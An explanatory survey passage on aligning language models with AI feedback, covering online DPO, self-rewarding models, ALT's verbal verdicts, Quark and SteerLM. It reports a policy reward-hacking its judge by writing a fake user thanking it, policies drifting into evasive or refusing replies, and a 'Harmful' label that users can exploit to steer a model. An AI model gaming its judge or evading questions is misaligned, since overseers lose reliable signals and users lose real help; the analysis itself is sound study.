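As in the main Google experiments on RLAIF, the policies started from a fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, the judge was PaLM 2-L, and the tasks were summarisation and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the HH dataset. For harmlessness, the judge had to pick the reply that was both helpful and harmless, with harmlessness taking priority, which reduces the incentive to refuse everything. Three people then scored replies from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

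| Task | Online DPO wins | Tie | Offline DPO wins | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The differences are large and don't depend on the details of DPO. With two similar loss functions, IPO and SLiC, the online versions won 65% and 71% of comparisons on summarisation and lost under 4%.

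However, online DPO differed from offline DPO in both its pairs, which were fresh rather than old, and its labels, which came from PaLM 2-L rather than people. Training a policy offline on PaLM 2-L's labels would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not report doing so.

He and colleagues later found the same ordering, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator. Online DPO beat the reference replies 78% of the time on summarisation and 90% on helpfulness, against 67% and 81% for offline DPO. But its helpful replies averaged 654 characters and the offline policy's only 275, and AI judges tend to rate long replies higher. The extra length does not seem necessary for a high win rate, since a policy that learned from a judge's scores, using the researchers' own algorithm, won 93% of the time with replies averaging 362 characters.

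#### Comparison with RLHF

Guo and colleagues also had people compare summaries from four policies at once. The raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF with a reward model 3%, with ties in the other 26%. The online policy wrote noticeably longer summaries, but it also scored higher among summaries of similar length. The researchers did not run this four-way human comparison on dialogue, so the evidence that online feedback beats RLHF comes mainly from summarisation.

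The researchers also tested the reward model as a substitute for the judge it learned from, by training another online DPO policy with RLAIF's reward model choosing between the fresh replies. According to Gemini Pro, a separate Google model, this policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy that used the judge directly. Both versions choose between two replies, so the result avoids the change of task that complicated the earlier comparison between direct RLAIF and a reward model. Staleness may not fully explain the result, because the reward model may also have been a poor copy of the judge. The training followed the earlier Google recipe, in which the reward model was much smaller than PaLM 2-L.

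### The size of the judge

Online DPO loses most of its advantage when the judge is small. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with three sizes of PaLM 2 as the judge and kept the policy at the smallest size. The table gives the share of comparisons that online DPO won, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Judge | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
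|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

The smallest judge, which was the same size as the policy, still produced a large improvement over SFT, but the result was no better than RLHF and worse than offline DPO. Human raters saw smaller differences. They scored the policy trained with this judge 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for RLHF and 3.46 for offline DPO.

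This partly answers whether fresh pairs or better labels made the difference. PaLM 2-XS is a bad judge of summaries, as the earlier Google study found, yet fresh pairs with its noisy labels were about as useful as old pairs with human labels. Freshness therefore does seem to help, but the decisive wins also needed a strong judge.

A judge can be weaker than the policy and still improve it. When PaLM 2-XS judged the helpfulness of replies from a larger PaLM 2-S policy, the trained policy beat its SFT starting point 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, those rates rose to 92% and 89%.

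Using a language model as the judge takes considerable compute. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. If each pair is judged in both orders, that is over half a million calls to the judge. A judge that reasons at length needs even more compute. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy is Claude Haiku 4.5, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 evaluates its research plans using up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The paper treats training directly on Opus's scores as the best achievable result, but impractical.

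### Changing only the judge's instructions

As with Constitutional AI, a developer can change what a model is trained to do by rewriting the judge's instructions. Guo and colleagues tested this on reply length by training three helpfulness policies that differed only in the judge's instructions.

| Judge's instructions | Average reply | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 tokens | 4.08 |
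| Helpful and short | about 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 tokens | 3.26 |

The "short" version added little more than a one-sentence instruction for the judge to prefer the shorter of two replies of similar quality. The policies' replies became shorter but scored lower. The "very short" policy kept less than a tenth of the original improvement over the SFT model, which scored 3.19. Some of this loss may come from people's preference for long replies.

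The same study contains a more useful example of editing the prompt. In early runs, the policy learned to hack the reward by continuing the conversation itself, writing a line in which the user thanked the assistant for being very helpful. The researchers stopped this by adding a sentence that told the judge to treat such replies as unhelpful. The fix was quick, but it worked only because somebody had read the outputs and noticed the problem.

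Length is an easy target because it is a count of tokens. The experiment does not show that a judge would follow a subtle instruction, such as one about when to refuse a request, as reliably as it followed an instruction to prefer short replies.

### When the policy is its own judge

A developer with no larger model to use as a judge can have the model judge its own replies. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a reply. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, averaged over three attempts. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a preference pair for DPO. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they refreshed the pairs only twice, once for each round of DPO, and the judge changed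 along with the policy.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the final model beat the SFT baseline 62.5% of the time and lost 9.8% of the time. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% before self-training to 81.7% after two rounds. This rise attracted attention because it suggests that a model could keep improving as both writer and judge. But the human-ranked evaluation examples had already raised agreement by much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The average reply grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Gains on mathematics and reasoning were small, and the researchers did no safety evaluation.

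Without a larger judge, training loses the extra accuracy that made PaLM 2-L so much more useful than PaLM 2-XS, as well as an independent check. If the model can't detect that a claim is false, it may both make the claim and reward it. Tayal and colleagues' survey of self-correction similarly reports that models, especially small ones, do worse when the source of criticism misses the same errors they do.

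Another danger arises if each update changes the judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by training Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts with its own judgements, using GPT-5's judgements as the reference. Without intervention, the model's judgements initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and its safety score rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then flipped some correct labels, lowering the initial match to 72.1%, and compared training with a judge that changed with the policy to training with a frozen judge. Both versions made the same first update, but by the third round the policy with the changing judge had lost a further 12.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the policy with the frozen judge.

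The errors were artificial, but the comparison was well controlled, and freezing the judge seems to be an easy precaution. It prevented most of the additional damage without making the judge any larger. However, it also keeps the judge from improving, which was the purpose of the self-rewarding method.

### The imitation objection

A developer could also skip the comparisons, have the large judge write the replies itself, and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many reported gains from AI feedback come from using a stronger model to judge the replies than to write the SFT examples, so the feedback makes up for poor examples.

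Their experiment used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5. They trained several open models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the better reply in each pair.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

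In the evaluation, AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the policies' replies to 805 instructions with an older OpenAI model's replies. GPT-4 used the same prompt as it had for the training labels, which should have favoured the policies trained on its choices.

Feedback typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. Yet SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model tested. For Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues report a gain of 14.4 points from DPO and roughly 20 from SFT on GPT-4's answers. PPO with a reward model added only 3.4 points, although they had little computing power for that test. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT examples and judged the pairs, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude filled both roles.

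They conclude that feedback clearly beats SFT only when the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the SFT examples and the policy's base model is good enough to benefit. The base model affected the win rate more than whose replies were in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own replies and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

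A toy model shows why imitation can work better than feedback. It has 100 possible replies, ranked by quality. The strong model usually picks replies around the 80th percentile and the weak policy around the 40th. Imitation moves the weak policy directly to around the 80th percentile, while feedback can only reinforce replies the policy already writes, which are rarely that good.

I find no such control in the work on online feedback. Guo and colleagues never trained a policy to imitate PaLM 2-L, so their large wins with that judge are open to the same objection.

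### Replies to the objection

The evaluation may also have favoured imitation, because GPT-4 graded policies that had copied it, and language models tend to prefer text like their own. Sharma and colleagues used no human raters, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also limit their claim to following instructions and accept that AI feedback may be a cheap way to train for safe behaviour.

Language-model feedback works even when there is no stronger model to imitate. The PaLM 2-S policy improved with a judge smaller than itself. In the earlier Google study, a policy became more helpful when scored by the model it started from, and the Norwegian policy became more fluent than its judge. A gap in ability between the judge and the policy can't explain these gains. Yuan and colleagues also found that adding only a model's best replies as SFT examples did not help, but pairing them with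 worse replies did.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They took a public preference dataset and removed replies from any model about as strong as, or stronger than, the ones they wanted to train. They then trained on the remaining preferred replies with SFT, or on the full pairs with DPO. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

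| Starting model | Before training | SFT on the winners | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker models made the model considerably worse, but learning from the difference between two weak replies helped slightly. Geng and colleagues argue that a pair shows a direction of improvement, which a good model can follow beyond the better reply. In a toy test, they trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per reply. SFT on replies with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, so the method is powerful but can overshoot badly.

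Their largest experiment, however, also weakens the case for a judge. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had learned from pairs that GPT-4o labelled at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these with pairs that needed no judge, always preferring a 3-billion-parameter model's reply to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a standard set of 11 benchmarks. A model can therefore learn something from preference pairs that it doesn't learn from imitation, but a developer may have cheaper ways to get those pairs.

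*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though its task is far from dialogue. It compares SFT and DPO for training a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Both versions use the same good examples, and the DPO version also uses synthetic examples of what to avoid. Small models trained on the DPO version's reconstructions scored between 2.4 and 16.7 points higher on five measures than those trained on the SFT version's.

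This evidence doesn't settle the case that matters most for online feedback, where the judge is much stronger than the policy. Sharma and colleagues ran DPO on fixed pairs, so it could not benefit from better replies as the policy improved, and their toy model suggests that this is where the method fell short. The missing experiment would train one policy on a large judge's choices between fresh replies and another on that judge's own answers, then have people compare the two policies' replies. Until someone runs it, a developer with access to a much stronger model has good reason to try imitating its answers first, especially since writing one answer can take less compute than reading and comparing two.

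## One-line verdicts that steer a small dialogue model

A policy can also learn by imitating its own replies, including the bad ones, if each has a label describing how good it was. The developer then asks for a reply that fits the best label. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) wrote these labels in ordinary words and called the method ALT. For their dialogue experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge each reply in one to four words.

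After training, the policy received much better verdicts, and the method required neither a reward model nor a numerical score. But the judge that trained the policy also graded it, and there are signs that the policy learned to sound sympathetic instead of answering.

### The training loop

The researchers started from a Pythia model that had already learned to imitate the replies people preferred in the HH dataset. They used only single-turn prompts, so the policy answered one user message and never had to continue a longer conversation. Each round of training works as follows:

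1. The policy writes 20 replies to each of 2,048 randomly drawn prompts, with a limit of 256 tokens per reply.
2. The judge reads each prompt and reply and picks one of four verdicts: "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful".
3. The researchers keep 8 replies per prompt, two with each verdict where possible, and throw out any that ran into the token limit.
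4. The policy trains on the kept replies for two passes. Each verdict goes in front of its prompt, and the policy learns to produce the reply that earned it.

In the first round, the policy writes its replies from the prompt alone. From the second round on, the phrase "Harmless and very helpful" precedes every prompt as the target feedback. The experiment ran for 20 rounds, and the finished policy needs the same phrase before each user's message.

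Suppose a user asks how to get wine out of a carpet. One reply recommends blotting it with cold water, and another changes the subject. The policy learns to produce the first reply after "Harmless and very helpful" and the second after "Harmless and not helpful". It trains on the reply that each verdict describes, not on a corrected version, although Tayal and colleagues describe ALT as learning to go from a critique to a correction.

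The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,v)\sim D}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v)\big)-\alpha\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v)\big)\Big],$$

where $v$ is the verdict and $D$ is the set of kept replies. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss with the verdict added to the prompt. The second is a KL penalty, with the two models in the opposite order from the penalty in RLHF. In the third, $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different replies. This term keeps the policy from repeating itself, so that the judge has a variety of replies to sort in later rounds.

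For dialogue, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.06 and dropped the KL penalty, so they did not have to keep a frozen copy of the starting model in memory. They needed the penalty in another experiment, on toxic text, because without it the policy could avoid toxicity by writing gibberish. They suspect this is because the toxicity experiment started from a plain pretrained model, while the dialogue experiment started from an SFT model.

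#### The judge's workload

The judge gives $2{,}048\times20=40{,}960$ verdicts per round and about 819,000 over the whole run, close to the 900,000 judgements estimated earlier for direct RLAIF on summarisation. At most 16,384 of the replies in each round go into training, so at least 60% of the verdicts only help to find enough replies of each kind. The researchers sampled 96 replies per prompt on another task, where a reward model did the scoring, but cut this to 20 for dialogue to save money.

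Each verdict takes little compute to generate, but the judge model has to process ten worked examples every time. The stages are separate, though, so a developer can run them on different hardware. The researchers generated replies on eight consumer graphics cards, sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo over the internet, and trained on two data-centre GPUs.

### Control codes, reward tokens and SteerLM

ALT is a form of conditional training, in which a model learns from labeled text and the labels later control what it writes. An early example is CTRL, a 2019 language model that learned to write in different styles from codes for each text's source, such as a particular Reddit forum. The name ALT is partly a reference to CTRL.

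*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) adapts conditional training to optimise a reward. The algorithm samples texts from the policy, scores them, sorts them by score into equal groups, and puts a new token in front of each text to mark its group. The policy trains on all the groups, then generates new texts after the best group's token. Quark keeps a KL penalty but has no value model.

Quark trained GPT-2 to produce less toxic text, with a Google toxicity classifier as the reward. The score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.527 to 0.196 with Quark and to 0.218 with PPO. On prompts like those used in training, human raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Compared with PPO's text, they found Quark's less toxic in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%, but more fluent and relevant overall.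 Quark therefore did about as well as PPO with a simpler setup.

NVIDIA's SteerLM uses numbers as labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how the developer first trains a model on human ratings to predict qualities such as helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. This model scores a large set of existing conversations, the policy trains on them with the scores attached, and the developer then asks the policy for high-scoring responses. The rating model serves as a reward model, so SteerLM simplifies policy training but still needs a reward model.

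### Why asking for a good verdict works

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the policy that wrote the replies, and let $p(v\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the judge gives verdict $v$ to reply $y$. Some replies with a given verdict are common because the policy writes them often, and others because the judge nearly always gives them that verdict. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,v)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(v\mid x,y)}{Z(x,v)},\qquad Z(x,v)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,p(v\mid x,y').$$

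Here $Z(x,v)$ is the overall chance that the old policy earns verdict $v$ on this prompt. SFT pushes a model towards the distribution of its training data, so training on replies with their verdicts pushes the policy towards $\pi^*$. Asking the trained policy for the best verdict then gives the old policy's replies, reweighted by how likely the judge is to give each one that verdict. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) develop this account in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had already derived the same formula for SteerLM's numerical labels in *HelpSteer2*.

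Keeping equal numbers of replies with each verdict changes how often each verdict appears in training, but not which replies come with it, and Luo and colleagues show that the ideal solution stays the same. Throwing out unfinished replies distorts what the policy learns. It then imitates only replies that ended within 256 tokens, so it learns to write short replies even if length does not affect the judge's verdicts.

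#### The hidden reward

The same policy would result from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward were the logarithm of the probability of the target verdict, $v^+$. Leaving out the prompt to save space, the objective is

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p(v^+\mid y)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\\
&=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(v^+\mid y)}{\pi(y)}\\
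&=\log Z(v^+)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line writes out both averages and combines the logarithms. The third replaces the numerator with $Z(v^+)\,\pi^*(y)$. Training cannot change $Z(v^+)$. The remaining divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy under this objective.

This is a special case of a general result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) showed that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to updating the starting model on evidence from the reward. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also explains. Setting $r=\log p(v^+\mid y)$ and $\beta=1$ gives $\pi^*$.

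ALT therefore optimises the judge's opinion, just as direct RLAIF does, even though its training data contains no numbers. Replacing a score with words does not in itself protect against reward hacking. Because the reward is logarithmic, raising the chance of approval from 1% to 2% adds as much reward as raising it from 40% to 80%. A reply that the judge never approves has a reward of minus infinity, so an ideal policy never writes it.

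The two methods also minimise different divergences from the ideal policy $\pi^*$. SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to replies that are likely under $\pi^*$. Reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalises it for producing replies that are unlikely under $\pi^*$. A small policy that cannot match $\pi^*$ exactly will therefore tend to produce more varied replies under SFT than under reinforcement learning. SFT is also more practical because it needs only the judge's verdicts and not its probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

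#### A worked example

Suppose the policy has only three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | Starting probability | Chance of the target verdict | Product | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The products add up to 0.33, the starting policy's chance of earning the target verdict. Dividing each product by 0.33 gives the probabilities after one round. If the policy then generates new replies and trains only on those, the judge's preferences reweight the probabilities again. The chance of the target verdict rises from 33% to 55% after one round and 67% after two.

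After $k$ ideal rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(v^+\mid y)^k$. By the general formula, this is the policy that reinforcement learning would reach with $\beta=1/k$. Each round keeps the policy fairly close to the previous one, but the constraint to stay near the starting model weakens as rounds are repeated. Twenty ideal rounds would correspond to a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong as that of a single round, and the dialogue experiment had no explicit penalty to counter this.

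The judge's errors also compound, because each round of training amplifies the same error. Suppose B is a good answer and C is an empty but friendly one that the judge overrates. The policy starts out writing B one and a half times as often as C. After two rounds it writes C more than twice as often as B, and after ten it would write C nearly 700 times as often.

Real training is less extreme because the policy matches $\pi^*$ only roughly, and any older replies left in the training set slow the change. If the judge always gives the same reply the same verdict, the chances in the table become 0 or 1. One ideal round would then remove every reply without the top verdict, and later rounds would change nothing. In practice, later rounds help because the policy must learn the judge's pattern from a limited number of examples, and a better policy supplies more examples of top-rated replies. Replies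 that the judge wrongly approves would still remain after every round.

Fine-tuning only on the replies with the top verdict is simpler and would ideally give the same result as ALT. ALT is therefore worth using only if a real model learns more when it also sees bad replies that are correctly labeled. This is plausible, because Yuan and colleagues found that a model's best replies helped only when training paired them with worse ones. But the dialogue experiment did not include the simpler method as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much the bad replies contributed.

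### Results on dialogue

Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 prompts from the HH test set. Over the 20 rounds, the number of replies the judge labeled "Harmless and very helpful" rose by 49%, and the number it labeled "Harmful" fell by 50%. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% of replies to 45% would count as a 50% increase.

They compared the policy with two others, one of which was a publicly available Pythia-2.8B that someone else had trained with DPO on the HH dataset. By the judge's verdicts, ALT produced fewer harmful replies than this model and came close to it overall.

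The other was their own version of SteerLM, which used the same judge and loop but turned the verdicts into numbers, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". This policy also became less harmful, but only by becoming less helpful. It refused questions or gave unrelated answers, and its share of replies in the two helpful categories was no higher than the SFT model's. ALT did better in every category.

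| Policy | Average reply | Replies cut off at 256 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | about 120 tokens | about 10% | close to the SFT model |
| SteerLM version | about 160 tokens | about 10% | very high |
| DPO | about 240 tokens | over 70% | similar to ALT |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, so a very high value suggests that the replies no longer read like normal text. In a published example, a user asks what to put in their sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the SteerLM version repeatedly insists that the sister is not a living person.

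ALT's favourable verdicts do not seem to come from padding, since its replies were closer in length to the SFT model's than the other two policies' replies were. ALT's replies hit the token limit about half as often as the SFT model's, as expected after training only on finished replies.

The lengths also make the comparison with DPO hard to interpret. More than 70% of the DPO model's replies were cut off by a length limit that played no part in its training. In the shampoo example, its reply rambles about guessing the sister's name until the text breaks off. The judge may have scored these replies lower for being incomplete or higher for being long. The DPO model had also never trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, while ALT had trained on hundreds of thousands of them. The DPO model still came out roughly level with ALT on ALT's own training signal, which is, if anything, to its credit.

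### Whether the replies improved

The policy learned to earn good verdicts from GPT-3.5-Turbo. No people rated its replies and no second judge checked the verdicts, so we don't know whether people would find the replies more helpful or less harmful. Lu and colleagues did ask people to rate Quark's outputs. Anthropic's early test with two reward models shows why an independent check matters.

The same paper's summarisation experiment is a good example of the problem. A reward model supplied the training signal for ALT and Quark, and GPT-4 then compared their summaries with those of a PPO policy.

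| Policy | Reward model's score | Win rate against PPO, by GPT-4 | Average summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 tokens |
| Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 tokens |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46 tokens |

In summarization, ALT and Quark both beat PPO on the score used to train them, but when GPT-4 judged the summaries, ALT only tied with PPO and Quark clearly lost. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4's preference for longer summaries. The dialogue results were evaluated only by the training signal, so they don't show whether the same gap exists in dialogue.

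#### The judge's worked examples

The prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't define helpfulness or harm. It relies on ten short exchanges with a verdict after each, and some of these would teach a judge to reward evasion:

- Someone asks how to kill a person, and the assistant says it can't help with that. The verdict is "Harmless and helpful".
- Someone asks what an ethnic slur means. When the assistant explains that it is a racist slur, the verdict is "Harmful". When it says that it doesn't know, the verdict is "Harmless and helpful".
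- Someone asks how to find out whether a partner is cheating. The assistant only asks for more detail about the situation. The verdict is "Harmless and very helpful".

The first is defensible, since a refusal may be the best available answer to such a question. The second is a mistake, because someone who meets an unfamiliar slur has good reason to ask about it, and falsely claiming not to know it doesn't help them. Still, a refusal gets only the second-best verdict, and the target feedback is the best one, which should limit how far the policy drifts towards refusing.

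The third example worries me more. Only two of the ten exchanges carry the top verdict, and in one of them the assistant only asks for details, without giving any help. A judge that follows this pattern will give its best verdict to replies that show interest and ask a question. A 2.8-billion-parameter model can easily produce such replies on any subject, but it often struggles to produce a correct and useful answer.

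The published reply to the shampoo question fits this pattern closely. The trained policy says it is sorry to hear about the user's difficult situation, offers to discuss possible solutions, and asks, "Can you tell me more about what you're trying to do". It treats a request for a harmless prank as a personal crisis and suggests nothing. One example can't show how common this is, and the SFT model also replied with a question. But the trained policy's reply resembles those of the early Anthropic policies that recommended therapy whenever a user seemed unhappy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo might well rate it very helpful.

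None of the ten exchanges shows a top-rated answer to a dangerous request either, so the judge has to infer what one would look like, as does the policy when the target feedback asks for it. One or two worked examples of the reasoned objections that Anthropic had hoped for might have helped considerably and would have taken little effort to add.

These faults come from the prompt, not the method. Abadal Lloret and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's verdicts depend on the prompt and can differ from human preferences, and they expect better judges to produce better policies. A developer using ALT today could choose a much stronger judge, and could also cheaply have people rate a few hundred replies to settle whether the improvement is real.

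### Words, numbers and new tokens

ALT's claimed novelty is its use of words as labels. A pretrained model already associates "helpful" and "harmful" with many kinds of text, so these labels have some meaning to it before ALT training starts. A new token like Quark's has no meaning to the model at first, and numeric labels such as "helpful:1" and "helpful:2" are almost the same.

The toxicity experiment is the clearest test because it replaced Quark's five tokens with five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and kept the same classifier as the reward source. The average worst toxicity score fell from 0.148 with Quark to 0.082 with ALT. On story-writing prompts, which neither policy had trained on, it fell from 0.193 to 0.113.

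The paper's headline result for this task, 62% less toxicity than PPO, is less reliable. Google updated its classifier after the Quark study, and the same Quark model now scored 0.148 instead of 0.196. The PPO figure of 0.218 comes from the older version, so some of the 62% reflects the change in classifier. The 45% reduction compared with Quark is the fairer number.

ALT also beat Quark on summarisation in GPT-4's comparisons. Abadal Lloret and colleagues stress that it matched PPO with about 20% of the data, counted in prompts (19,000 instead of 116,000). ALT makes up for having fewer prompts with far more sampling. In each of ten rounds, the policy wrote 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, so the reward model had to score nearly two million summaries.

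#### Numbers can work too

The SteerLM version in the ALT study, which failed on dialogue, used only SteerLM's label format and trained a very small policy. The original SteerLM gets its scores from a model trained on human ratings and learns mostly from existing conversations in a single long stage. The failure therefore doesn't show that numerical labels are bad in general.

Wang, Dong and colleagues had much better results when they trained Llama 3 70B, a model 25 times the size of Pythia-2.8B. They also improved the method. Ordinary SteerLM never checks whether the replies it writes for a given set of scores $a$ deserve those scores. SteerLM 2.0 has the trained model, $Q'$, write ten replies to each prompt and gives each one the weight

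$$w(y)=\frac{P(a\mid x,y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Q'(y\mid a,x)}.$$

The numerator is proportional to the posterior from Bayes' rule. A reply gets a large weight when it deserves the requested scores but the model writes it too rarely. ALT handles the same problem more simply by having the judge give new verdicts on the replies the policy writes when given the target feedback.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
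|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.96 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
| DPO, second stage | 8.09 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

MT-Bench has GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to questions with several parts, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick true answers over common misconceptions. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench but no better than plain SFT on the other two, where DPO was clearly ahead. The researchers also used MT-Bench to help choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores are somewhat inflated. All the methods except SFT relied on the same 70-billion-parameter reward model or the human ratings behind it. So conditional training with numbers can compete with PPO and DPO in a large model, but it has no general advantage.

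#### Labels in earlier stages of training

Conditional training has since spread beyond dialogue. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents and put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each one. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels only on documents from selected maths and code collections. It averaged 48.7 across benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same documents without labels.

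Cui and colleagues also ruled out a possibility that the ALT study left open, that a phrase like "Harmless and very helpful" might improve a model's replies even without special training. They gave the same labels at test time to the original model, which hadn't been trained with them, and used those results in the comparison. In a related experiment, a model trained with labels did no better than the original when its prompt had no label. The gain therefore came from teaching the model what the labels meant and then prompting it with the best one.

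When they applied the method to SFT, the gains were much smaller, between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three datasets. They suggest that SFT data is already uniformly good, so the labels have few differences in quality to mark. ALT avoids this problem by collecting bad replies on purpose. The SFT study mostly used benchmarks for mathematics, code and general knowledge, so it provides little evidence about whether verdicts make a dialogue model more considerate or safer.

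### What disappears from the pipeline

ALT removes most of the machinery of RLHF. The table compares its dialogue version with the standard pipeline using PPO.

| Component | RLHF with PPO | ALT on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Example replies for SFT | Yes | Yes, the preferred replies in the HH dataset |
| Preference pairs | Yes | Only as the source of those examples |
| Reward model | Yes | No |
| Value model | Yes | No |
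| Frozen copy of the starting model | Yes | No |
| Calls to a judge during training | No | About 41,000 per round |
| Label in front of every user's prompt | No | Yes |

The machine that trains the policy holds one network instead of four, the code is close to ordinary SFT, and there is no reward model to become outdated. People still influence training somewhat through the starting model, which was trained on replies that crowdworkers chose. The judge also has to pick from a short fixed list of verdicts, because a version that used free-form feedback on summaries did not improve on SFT.

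#### A control that others can use

The label creates a new risk. Up to a quarter of the replies in each round of training are labelled "Harmful", and the policy learns to produce such replies when given that label. Luo and colleagues confirmed that a policy trained on critiques gives far worse answers when prompted for bad ones. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the label fixed, but anyone who downloads the model can change it.

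Even a fixed label might lose its hold during a conversation. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a simple model of how a language model predicts text. Let $f$ be some feature of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. A model that has to guess $f$ predicts the next token $t$ after context $c$ with probability

$$p(t\mid c)=\sum_f p(t\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c).$$

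Whoever writes the context $c$ controls $p(f\mid c)$, the model's estimate of the feature $f$. Even a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift it. A label is meant to set $f$ in advance, but ALT's label is only more text in the same context, and a user can add text that conflicts with it.

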